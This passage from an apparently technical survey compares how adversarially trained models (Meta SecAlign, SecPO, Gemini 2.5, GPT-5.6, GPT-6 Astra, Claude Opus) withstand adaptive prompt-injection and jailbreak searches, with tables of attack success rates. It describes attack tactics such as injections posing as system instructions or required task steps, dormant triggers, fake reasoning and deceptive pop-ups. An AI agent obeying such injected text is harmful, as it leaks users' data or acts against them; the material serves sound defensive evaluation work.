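| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 5% | 96% | 37 |
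| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 6% | 94% | 61 |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 | 4% | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 4% | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 0% | 64% | 93 |
| MELON | 23% | 95% | 13 | 0% | 84% | 77 |

With no added defence, training cut the static ASR from 35% to 5%, but under the search it protected only about three more tasks out of 80. The other rows show a similar pattern. Except with MELON, the two models' search ASRs differ by at most four percentage points, and with PIGuard the trained model did slightly worse.

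The training did make attacks take more work. The median number of queries at least doubled in every row, and with MELON it rose almost sixfold. With no added defence it went from 14 to 37, or from about two rounds of mutation to about five at eight injections per round. Jain and colleagues would give a defence credit for this, but three extra rounds are unlikely to deter anyone. The model offers essentially no protection by Nasr and colleagues' own standard.

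The medians exclude tasks on which the search failed. This hardly affects the median for Meta SecAlign alone, where there were only about three failures. The effect is larger in the PIGuard row, where the search failed on over a third of the tasks. Counting each of those failures as more than 800 queries would raise the median well above 93. The medians therefore understate the number of queries an attack needs, especially against the strongest defences.

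A static ASR near zero also failed to predict resistance to adaptive search in other models. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, had a static ASR of 0% with no added defence, but the search succeeded on 75% of its tasks, with a median of 58 queries. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel would raise the success rate, because a single search usually stops making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

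These rates are percentages of tasks, while the 39% for Llama 2 is a percentage of prompts in an archive, so they aren't directly comparable. The rates for Llama 3.3 and Meta SecAlign can be compared with each other because both are measured over tasks.

### Reinforcement learning against StruQ and circuit breakers

Of the three defences, Nasr and colleagues tested only Meta SecAlign with the evolutionary search. They tested StruQ and circuit breakers with their reinforcement-learning attacker, which they gave the methods section of each defence's paper.

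Against StruQ, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task. The attacker could add text before the data, and it succeeded in every case the researchers tested. Most of its attempts imitated instructions from the system itself. StruQ's training had taught the model to ignore stray requests, but a convincing imitation of a trusted instruction still worked.

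Nasr and colleagues' attacker, which worked through text, reached an attack success rate of 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench's harmful requests. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) by changing the models' input embeddings directly, but they cautioned that this might not carry over to attackers who can only type text.

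These results show that the weaknesses exist, but not how much harder the defences make them to find. Nasr and colleagues report no query counts for the reinforcement-learning attacks and no matching attack on the same models without the defences, so an ASR of 100% could mean that training made no difference or that it made the attacker work ten times as hard.

The attacker also had more information than a typical user. Its score included the probability that the target assigned to the desired text, which many commercial services don't reveal. An attacker can also game such scores. With StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times because that made the model likely to echo it. The researchers checked by hand to try to rule out such tricks.

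### People against the search

The researchers compared the search with human attackers on 29 AgentDojo scenarios, which covered several models and all the defences they had tested on that benchmark. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The search had 800 queries per scenario, while the best participant needed as few as 50.

The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the search ran once with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs, so repeated searches would probably have broken more scenarios. Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search.

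Someone eventually broke every scenario, although most human attempts failed. In the challenges for which the paper gives results by model, between 0% and 44% of submissions worked, depending on the model and defence. Many of these systems would therefore look fairly safe if judged only by the share of attempts that succeeded.

The comparison mainly shows that this search can miss attacks that people find, so its ASR is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

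### Whether tool calls explain the failure

AgentDojo was arguably an unfair test of Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the model was trained on ordinary requests, such as recipes, with no tool calls. The training may work well on such requests but fail to carry over to assistants that use tools.

Chen, Peng and colleagues' results count against this explanation. They ran the evolutionary search on SEP, a set of plain instruction-following tasks with inserted instructions, which closely resembles Meta SecAlign's training, and allowed up to 800 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. When the models had Meta SecAlign's training, the search succeeded on 89.1% of tasks against Llama 3.1 8B and 93.7% against Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model from Alibaba. It succeeded on every task against both models without the training. Meta SecAlign therefore offered little protection even without tool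 calls.

The same researchers later trained a model that resists the search on AgentDojo, and its training contained no tool calls either, so their absence can't be the main reason Meta SecAlign failed.

The quality of the training attacks is a better explanation. A question about yoga is plainly out of place in a task about an omelette, and a model can learn to ignore such text. But many of the injections that Nasr and colleagues' search found present the attacker's task as a step the assistant must complete before it can help the user. Chen, Peng and colleagues looked at 481 fixed injections from another benchmark, DTaP, that were close in meaning to the user's task. These attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the original Qwen model and 55.1% of the time after Meta SecAlign's training.

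*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found a different gap by testing injections that lie dormant until the user's next message. Meta SecAlign 70B resisted every immediate attack across 2,002 AgentDojo episodes, but 11.8% of the dormant attacks succeeded. The model's training examples had covered only a single turn, whereas a dormant instruction was already in the conversation history when the user's message triggered it.

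### Why other retests disagree

Other researchers tested Meta SecAlign in 2026 and reported attack success rates from 5% to 100%. Much of the variation comes from how strong the attacks were.

At the low end is *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which used six automated attacks on AgentDojo, including a genetic search. On average, they succeeded 12.5% of the time against a small Qwen model with Meta SecAlign's training, and 5% of the time against the Llama 3.1 8B version. This looks like a direct contradiction of Nasr and colleagues. But the same attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time against these models with no defence at all, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search broke undefended Llama 3.3 70B on every task. Attacks that usually fail against an undefended model can't show that a defence is strong. (Small models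 may also be too clumsy with tools to complete an attacker's task even when they try.)

*PISmith* (2026) reports results for weak and strong attacks on the same model, Meta SecAlign 8B. With one attempt per task, PAIR, TAP and a third search method had average success rates between 11% and 21% across 13 benchmarks, while a reinforcement-learning attacker averaged 87%. With ten attempts, the reinforcement-learning attacker averaged 100%. Testing only the search methods would have suggested that the defence held up well. The reinforcement-learning attacker was trained on only 100 question-answering examples, yet it worked on all 12 other benchmarks.

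TAP's results depend heavily on the testing conditions. Its average success rate was 11% in *PISmith*, but Chen, Peng and colleagues measured 84.6% against the same kind of 8B model. They counted a task as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked, and they used different tasks, a different attacker model and a different judge.

Attackers with access to the model's parameters also do well. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues report that GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against Meta SecAlign 70B and 98.1% of the time against the original model. *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents design new gradient attacks by experimenting on other models. The best of these forced Meta SecAlign 70B to print a chosen word 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the strongest existing method the researchers had tuned. Printing a word is an easier goal than making an assistant send an email, so these figures aren't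 comparable with the AgentDojo results.

The revised Meta SecAlign paper acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and cites Nasr and colleagues' search as an example.

### Training on attacks found by search

Their fuller reply is *SecPO*, which attributes Meta SecAlign's failure to weak training attacks and to the loss function. Its authors include Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who worked on both StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and Chawin Sitawarin, who helped write StruQ and then ran the evolutionary search for Nasr and colleagues.

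The researchers put PAIR inside the training loop to get stronger attacks. For each training example, PAIR runs eight searches of 30 rounds against the current model, producing 240 candidate injections. A judge scores the replies, and the best injection goes into the training example. With 19,157 examples, this comes to about 4.6 million replies from the model in training. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. The researchers also tried perturbing embeddings, a method that takes less compute and that Xhonneux and colleagues used against jailbreaks, but found no improvement over ordinary text injections.

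The fault they see in the loss function is that DPO measures progress from the original model's behaviour under attack, which is exactly the behaviour a developer wants to get rid of. SecPO measures it from the original model's behaviour on the same request without the injection, written $x$:

$$L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_{\theta}(x')-\Delta_{\theta_0}(x)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the original model prefers the recipe by 40 when there is no injection, and the answer about yoga by 40 when there is one. Partway through training, the model prefers the recipe by 20 despite the injection. DPO measures this as an improvement of 60 and treats the example as nearly finished. SecPO measures it as 20 short of its target, the original model's 40 without an injection. With $\beta=0.1$, the value the researchers used, SecPO's training signal is over 350 times as strong as DPO's. The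 two losses behave almost identically for injections that didn't work on the original model. CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues' method for jailbreaks, also uses the original model's behaviour without an attack as its reference.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with less compute by reusing the injections that PAIR had found during Llama's training, without running a new search against Qwen. The table shows the share of SEP tasks on which each attack succeeded at least once. The two searches had up to 800 attempts per task, and the *PISmith* attacker had ten.

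| Training | Llama 8B: evolutionary | Llama 8B: TAP | Llama 8B: PISmith | Qwen 27B: evolutionary | Qwen 27B: TAP | Qwen 27B: PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| DPO on PAIR's injections | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| SecPO on PAIR's injections | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

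Both changes helped a lot. The model never trained on the evolutionary search, TAP or *PISmith*, and the researchers trained a new *PISmith* attacker against each finished model. The resistance therefore extends beyond PAIR. However, TAP and the evolutionary search are similar to PAIR, since all three use a language model to rewrite injections based on a judge's feedback. The *PISmith* result is the best evidence of wider resistance because that attacker learns differently.

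On AgentDojo, the researchers repeated Nasr and colleagues' search with the original mutator, budget and 80 tasks. The search succeeded on 65 tasks (81.3%) against Qwen with no defensive training, 63 (78.8%) with Meta SecAlign's training and 7 (8.8%) with SecPO. Qwen completed 90.7% of the users' tasks after SecPO training, compared with 89.7% before.

Nasr and colleagues had concluded that only training with attacks optimised during the training itself gives meaningful robustness. The Qwen result doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because Qwen was trained on a fixed set of injections, found by attacking a different and much smaller model, and still did about as well as Llama, which had faced new attacks throughout training. Attacks made in advance can evidently work if they are strong enough. With the old loss, Llama did far better than Qwen against the evolutionary search. This could mean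 that optimising attacks during training helps when the loss is poor, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

### How far to trust the 8.8%

The result comes from SecPO's own developers, and outside groups have had little time to test it. The search succeeded on seven of only 80 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The researchers also ran the search unchanged, whereas an attacker who knew how SecPO works could rewrite the mutator's instructions, much as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON. SecPO was also not tested against human attackers, who had collectively done better than this search.

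More tests would be fairly cheap. Chen, Peng and colleagues released a version of the search that uses cheaper models, and they estimate that running it on all 80 tasks costs under $200 even if every attack fails.

It is also unclear whether the method would work as well against jailbreaks. Defenders have an advantage against prompt injection because the software around the model can mark the data field as untrusted, and the model can learn to ignore every instruction there. A jailbreak arrives in the user's message, which the model is supposed to obey, so the model has to judge the request by its content. SecPO's training doesn't cover malicious users, and it assumes the system always labels untrusted data correctly.

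Most of the seven attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The researchers found the same pattern in 140 successful attacks on DTaP. In 75 of those, the assistant also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only that would have noticed nothing wrong.

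## Gemini and later commercial assistants trained against prompt injection

Meta SecAlign and SecPO are research models that outsiders can download and attack. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also face prompt injection in commercial assistants that read users' email and browse the web. Much of what is known about those assistants comes from the developers.

The fullest account is Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections and then attacked it again. A set of injections written to beat Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But in one scenario, a new search found an injection that worked on Gemini 2.5 in 94.6% of test conversations. Published attack success rates for newer assistants are much lower,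 although many come from fixed lists of attacks, and few separate the effect of training from that of other safeguards.

### Four attacks on Gemini

In a typical test, the user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The email, written by an attacker, contains instructions to send the passport number to the attacker's address. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email function with that address and the correct passport number. A program can check this without relying on a judge's opinion.

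The attacker doesn't know the passport number or what else the user has said, so the same injection has to work in many conversations. The attacker is looking for

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\big[A\big(M(u,d,x),\,d\big)\big]$$

where $u$ is what the user has written, $d$ is the private data, and $M(u,d,x)$ is Gemini's output after it reads both along with the injection $x$. The function $A$ is 1 if the output sends $d$ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. To estimate the average, the researchers wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario, used some to search for injections and kept others for testing. ASR here is the share of test conversations in which the best injection works. This is a demanding target for an attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search could write a different injection for every task, so its rates aren't comparable with these.

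Shi and colleagues used four automated attacks:

- **Actor-Critic.** One model writes an injection, and the attacker obtains the probability that Gemini will make the desired function call. A second model uses this probability to suggest improvements.
- **Beam Search.** The program adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise the same probability. It maintains several candidates at once and drops the weakest, which makes it a simple evolutionary search without recombination.
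- **TAP.** This is the tree search from earlier sections, and it sees only Gemini's output. Scores from a judge gave it little to work with, because an injection either steals the data or doesn't. The researchers instead counted the edits needed to turn Gemini's output into the desired function call, which gave near misses a better score than complete failures.
- **Linear Generation.** A model reads successful injections and adapts them to new scenarios. It can produce thousands of varied injections in the time the other attacks take to find a handful, so the researchers used it mainly to make training data.

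In every scenario, at least one of the first three attacks produced an injection that worked against Gemini 2.0 without added defences in over 70% of the test conversations. TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly every scenario. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

### Turning attacks into training data

The researchers first created conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. They then used Linear Generation, with injections from the first three attacks as examples, to generate many thousands more injections, and trained the model on the ones that worked.

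Each injection also needed a good response. The researchers got these from the model itself by adding a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal the user's private information. They kept only responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user asked. Training on these responses in effect taught Gemini to behave without the warning as it had with it. Using the model's own responses also kept the training data close to its normal output, which reduced the risk of damaging its other abilities.

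This part of the training used a collection prepared in advance. The team also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared responses, but the paper doesn't say whether the attacks changed as the model learned.

The training examples included attacks that used the email function but none that used the calendar function, so that the researchers could test whether any resistance carried over to it.

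### Gemini 2.5 under a new search

The table compares the two models when the attacker is trying to obtain a passport number. Both are Flash models, the smaller and faster versions of Gemini, and neither has any external defences. The query counts are totals for the search up to the point where it found its best injection.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0: ASR | Gemini 2.0: queries | Gemini 2.5: ASR | Gemini 2.5: queries |
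|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 2,700 | 53.6% | 2,160 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 540 | 40.8% | 1,560 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 12,519 | 4.2% | 12,519 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 4,320 | 94.6% | 2,160 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 16,740 | 59.6% | 12,480 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 125,188 | 0% | no success |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, but this figure is in percentage points. Beam Search accounts for much of the reduction. For the two attacks that produce ordinary-language prompts, the average reduction is about 29 points.

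Similarly, R2D2 strongly resisted strings of odd tokens but was much less resistant to fluent text. Some of the apparent resistance to Beam Search may also reflect a failure of the search. When the researchers tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks optimised against the defended model did worse than attacks written for the undefended one in 8 of 24 cases. The researchers suspect that the defences in those cases left the search without a useful signal, like the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers. Beam Search relies on small changes in probability, so adversarial training could have caused the same problem.

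The most worrying result is for TAP on the calendar, where training barely reduced the success rate and the search found its best injection with half as many queries as before. The absence of calendar attacks from the training data may not explain this, because the other two attacks lost more of their effectiveness on the calendar than on email. The table covers only one type of private data and two tools, which is too few to show how well the training carries over to new tools.

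Gemini 2.5 looked far more robust against the old injections. The drop in ASR from 92% to 18% was measured by replaying 1,799 of these prompts, covering five tools that the model had not seen in its adversarial training. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had run only this test. A developer who tested Llama 2 only on its old attacks could have made the same mistake.

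### How much the training contributed

Adversarial training is only one of the differences between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. The paper has no results for a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data, which would have been a proper control. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to hijack, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow injected ones better. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. But other changes to the model may have made it more robust, in which case the training helped less.

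The tests also used the same three search algorithms that had supplied the training data. The searches started from scratch against the new model, but they don't show how well Gemini 2.5 would resist a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. The researchers say its protection against unknown attacks can't be quantified.

The researchers put the warning they had used to make training data back into the prompt and attacked the calendar function with TAP. This comparison helps distinguish the effect of training from that of an added safeguard.

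| TAP on the calendar function | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

A short warning at the end of the prompt protected against attacks far more than switching to an adversarially trained model did. This is a little surprising, because the training was meant to teach Gemini to behave as if the warning were there, but it evidently hadn't learned to do so on the calendar function.

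The warning is not a practical replacement for training. People sometimes want an assistant to share private details, for instance when booking a flight, and a blanket instruction against it would interfere with those requests. The researchers also suspect that the warning is fitted too closely to their test, in which the attacker always wants a single function call that leaks data. Other attacks, such as making the assistant delete a file, would not need to leak anything.

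As evidence that the training did no harm, they cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. That score put it level with other leading models, and they conclude that adversarial training need not make a model less useful. The score is consistent with that conclusion, but people on LMArena mostly judge conversations, so a model could score well and still be too suspicious of harmless instructions in an email.

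### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI has put more computation into its attackers than any of the academic projects. It described an early attacker in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages for the user. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections against this agent. The attacker can test a draft injection in a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again.

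OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's private reasoning. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that still worked and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI did not report how often attacks succeeded against the agent before or after this training. The same update also strengthened the safeguards around the model, so even comparing those rates would not have isolated the effect of the training. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved.

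OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play against a varied group of defenders. The attacker earns a reward when a prompt injection works, and a defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps the attacker separate from the models it releases, as Paulus and colleagues recommended.

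GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, with scenarios it had not trained on, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, by contrast, people collectively did better than the automated search. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts on either side or the number of people, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from GPT-Red being a better attacker and how much from the humans being less persistent.

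GPT-Red also broke a live system, an AI-run vending machine that the company Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the machine and then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker with a good simulation can evidently search for attacks in private and send the target only the finished one, so limiting the number of queries would do little to stop it.

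### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one family of direct injections that insert fake reasoning for the model to continue. These worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the training did not affect the model's general abilities or make it start refusing legitimate requests, but gives no figures for this.

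The 0.05% figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the attacker it was trained against, which is the easiest of the three tests set out earlier. GPT-Red can adjust its prompts to the target's replies, but it finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. A new copy of GPT-Red trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a much better test.

Other results were less favorable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones. On a benchmark of these indirect attacks maintained by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time, according to the Claude Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is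 Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Both models were adversarially trained, because OpenAI had been training its models against earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.3. Still, if the finished GPT-Red had brought a large general improvement, some of it should have appeared in these results.

Meanwhile, results on known attacks had stopped being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to the model, reports a perfect score on known injections delivered through connected apps. GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%. OpenAI dropped the test from its next major system card because recent models all scored so well.

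OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra also trained against automated attackers. On OpenAI's evaluation with GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the estimated share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. The two factors aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's evaluation counts single attempts, but they suggest that Astra improved more against the kind of attacker it had trained on.

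The Gray Swan figure also applies to what OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra. The card doesn't explain which safeguards that checkpoint had, or whether GPT-5.6 Sol had equivalent ones in the comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% came from adversarial training.

The card's jailbreak tests suit this purpose better because they ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In the fixed tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Another test used attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. This is decent evidence that its robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on, though the tests covered jailbreaks rather than prompt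 injection, and OpenAI ran them itself.

### Claude and repeated attempts

Anthropic's figures show how quickly risk grows when an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

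VentureBeat reported the main results of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 by type of task. In a coding environment, prompt injection attacks failed in all 200 attempts without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

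These two percentages measure the model with and without its safeguards, which few published results do. The safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. The percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered only 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards prevented failures in three of them. The contrast with coding, where the same model had no failures, is more striking. A single robustness figure for a model can hide large differences between tasks.

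The table lists the published rates. "Gray Swan IPI" is the company's indirect prompt injection benchmark. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% in 200 | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Off |
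| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | – | 57.1% in 200 | On |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan IPI, from Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan IPI, from Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Unclear |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan IPI, from Anthropic | – | 16.5% in 15 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI, from Anthropic | – | 20.0% in 15 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI, from OpenAI | – | 27.0% in 15 | Unclear |
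| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan IPI, from OpenAI | – | 8.5% in 15 | On |

Claude Opus 5 has the lowest attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running the model failed in all 129 test scenarios. Zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and the result applies to Anthropic's own software, so the model's training may not be the only reason the attacks failed. These figures also can't isolate how much adversarial training contributed to the improvement over Opus 4.8, because the two models differ in many other ways.

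Even a very low attack success rate can matter for an assistant that reads a lot of untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker combining known techniques had a 1% success rate against Anthropic, and describes that as a meaningful risk.

### The limits of Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan is independent of the developers, and its benchmark is the closest thing to a common standard for commercial models. But the version OpenAI used is a list of 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in early 2026. The 15 attempts use attacks from this list. An attacker who instead rewrote each attack after seeing it fail would probably be more effective.

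The attacks are good because they come from competitions in which entrants tried to hijack AI agents, but the latest date from April, before the release of either Opus 5 or Astra. The test therefore resembles the replay of old injections on Gemini 2.5, which had an 18% success rate, more than the new search, which had a success rate of up to 94.6%. A search would not necessarily break Opus 5 nearly every time, but neither model's Gray Swan score can rule that out. GPT-5 Mini is a discouraging precedent, because it resisted a fixed template and then usually failed under Nasr and colleagues' search.

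The scores are also hard to compare across documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, perhaps because the two companies selected different attacks or used different settings. Opus 5's 2.0% comes from one card and Astra's 8.5% from the other, so these differences may also explain part of the gap between them.

### An independent test of web-agent defences

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues at the University of Utah published *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, which tested an adaptive attacker against agents that browse websites by looking at screenshots. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the results don't measure how well Claude or GPT-6 Astra would do. The study does test many of the separate defences that a developer might put around such a model.

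The attack is a pop-up that looks like part of the site, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. Its button leads to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a malicious download. The screenshot doesn't show the address behind the button. The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three malicious outcomes into 180 pages. For each page and defence, a language model rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and its feedback on earlier versions. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times.

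They tested two kinds of agent, one that works only from screenshots and one that also receives a list of the buttons and text boxes on the page. The average success rate was 91.87% across ten defences for the first and 91.99% across eleven for the second.

These averages are a weaker measure of adaptation's effect than they appear to be, because the original pop-ups already worked 92.0% and 89.3% of the time with no defence, and most defences barely changed those rates. The adaptive attack made a large difference only where a defence had initially worked. SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots, held the original attack's success rate to 24.3% on the first kind of agent and 15.9% on the second, but the rates rose to 78.3% and 80.6% after at most ten rounds of rewriting. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, did best on the second kind of agent,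 where adaptation raised the success rate only from 70.4% to 74.1%. But it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

Pages optimised against the Qwen agents also worked, without further search, on agents running two other open models, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. Average success rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%. An attacker who can't query a commercial agent could likewise optimise pages against an open model, but these results don't show that the pages would work on the commercial agent.

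The pop-ups pose a different problem from an email that orders an assistant to forward a passport number. Signing in again when a session expires is often correct, and an agent that sees only the screenshot cannot check where the button leads. Most of the attacks that still worked against SecPO were similar. Training a model to ignore stray instructions is unlikely to help much when the instruction looks like part of the task.

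Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a detector on their pop-up pages. They used the 2-billion-parameter version of WARD, which its developers had already hardened against adaptive attacks in text. The success rate of the original pop-ups fell from 91.5% to zero on the first kind of agent and from 87.0% to zero on the second. But when the researchers replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the detector's false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%. It had learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would make a browser that relied on it very annoying to use. The researchers don't report searching for new attacks against the retrained detector, so some might still succeed.

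## Why a trained model becomes harder to elicit

Elicitation means getting a model to do something, or reveal information, that it wouldn't by default. Adversarial training usually makes this harder, so a prompt search succeeds less often or needs more queries than against the original model. That result alone doesn't show what the training changed. The model may have learned better what to refuse, or it may have learned to recognise one kind of attack that the next attacker won't use.

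The cause seems to differ from model to model. R2D2 mostly learned what its training attacks looked like, while models trained with SecPO learned something broader. Some searches probably fail because the model's replies no longer guide them, but the study that argues this most directly can't rule out a fault in its judge. There is little sign that training removes a model's ability to misbehave. When researchers trained models to hide a planted behaviour, they could still detect it.

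### Four explanations and their tests

In the harmless example from the first section, an attacker got a target to write "blue" by asking for a paint catalogue entry about a summer sky. Suppose the developer trains the target to refuse that prompt, and a new search then fails. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The target refuses a wider range of related prompts. It declines anything whose natural answer names a colour, including poems and weather reports that were not in its training.
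- The target recognises the surface patterns of known attacks. It declines catalogue entries on any subject, and a poem would still work.
- The target's replies give the search less signal. A poem would still work, but every failed attempt now draws the same bland reply, so the judge can't tell the search which attempts came close.
- The behaviour itself is weaker. The target has partly lost the link between a summer sky and the word "blue", and no prompt reliably restores it.

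These explanations can all be partly true of the same model, but they predict different results in further tests.

| Test | Wider refusal | Surface recognition | Lost signal | Weaker behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a new style | Mostly fail | Often succeed | Succeed if their scores still vary | Fail |
| A judge with finer grades | Little change | Little change | Success recovers | Little change |
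| A much larger budget | Success rises slowly | Success jumps when the search finds a new style | Success rises slowly | Success stays near zero |
| Attacks on embeddings | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed if gradients are still useful | Fail |
| Light fine-tuning | Behaviour returns quickly | Behaviour returns quickly | Behaviour returns quickly | Behaviour returns slowly |
| Harmless requests | More refusals on sensitive topics | More refusals of anything that looks like an attack | No change | No change |

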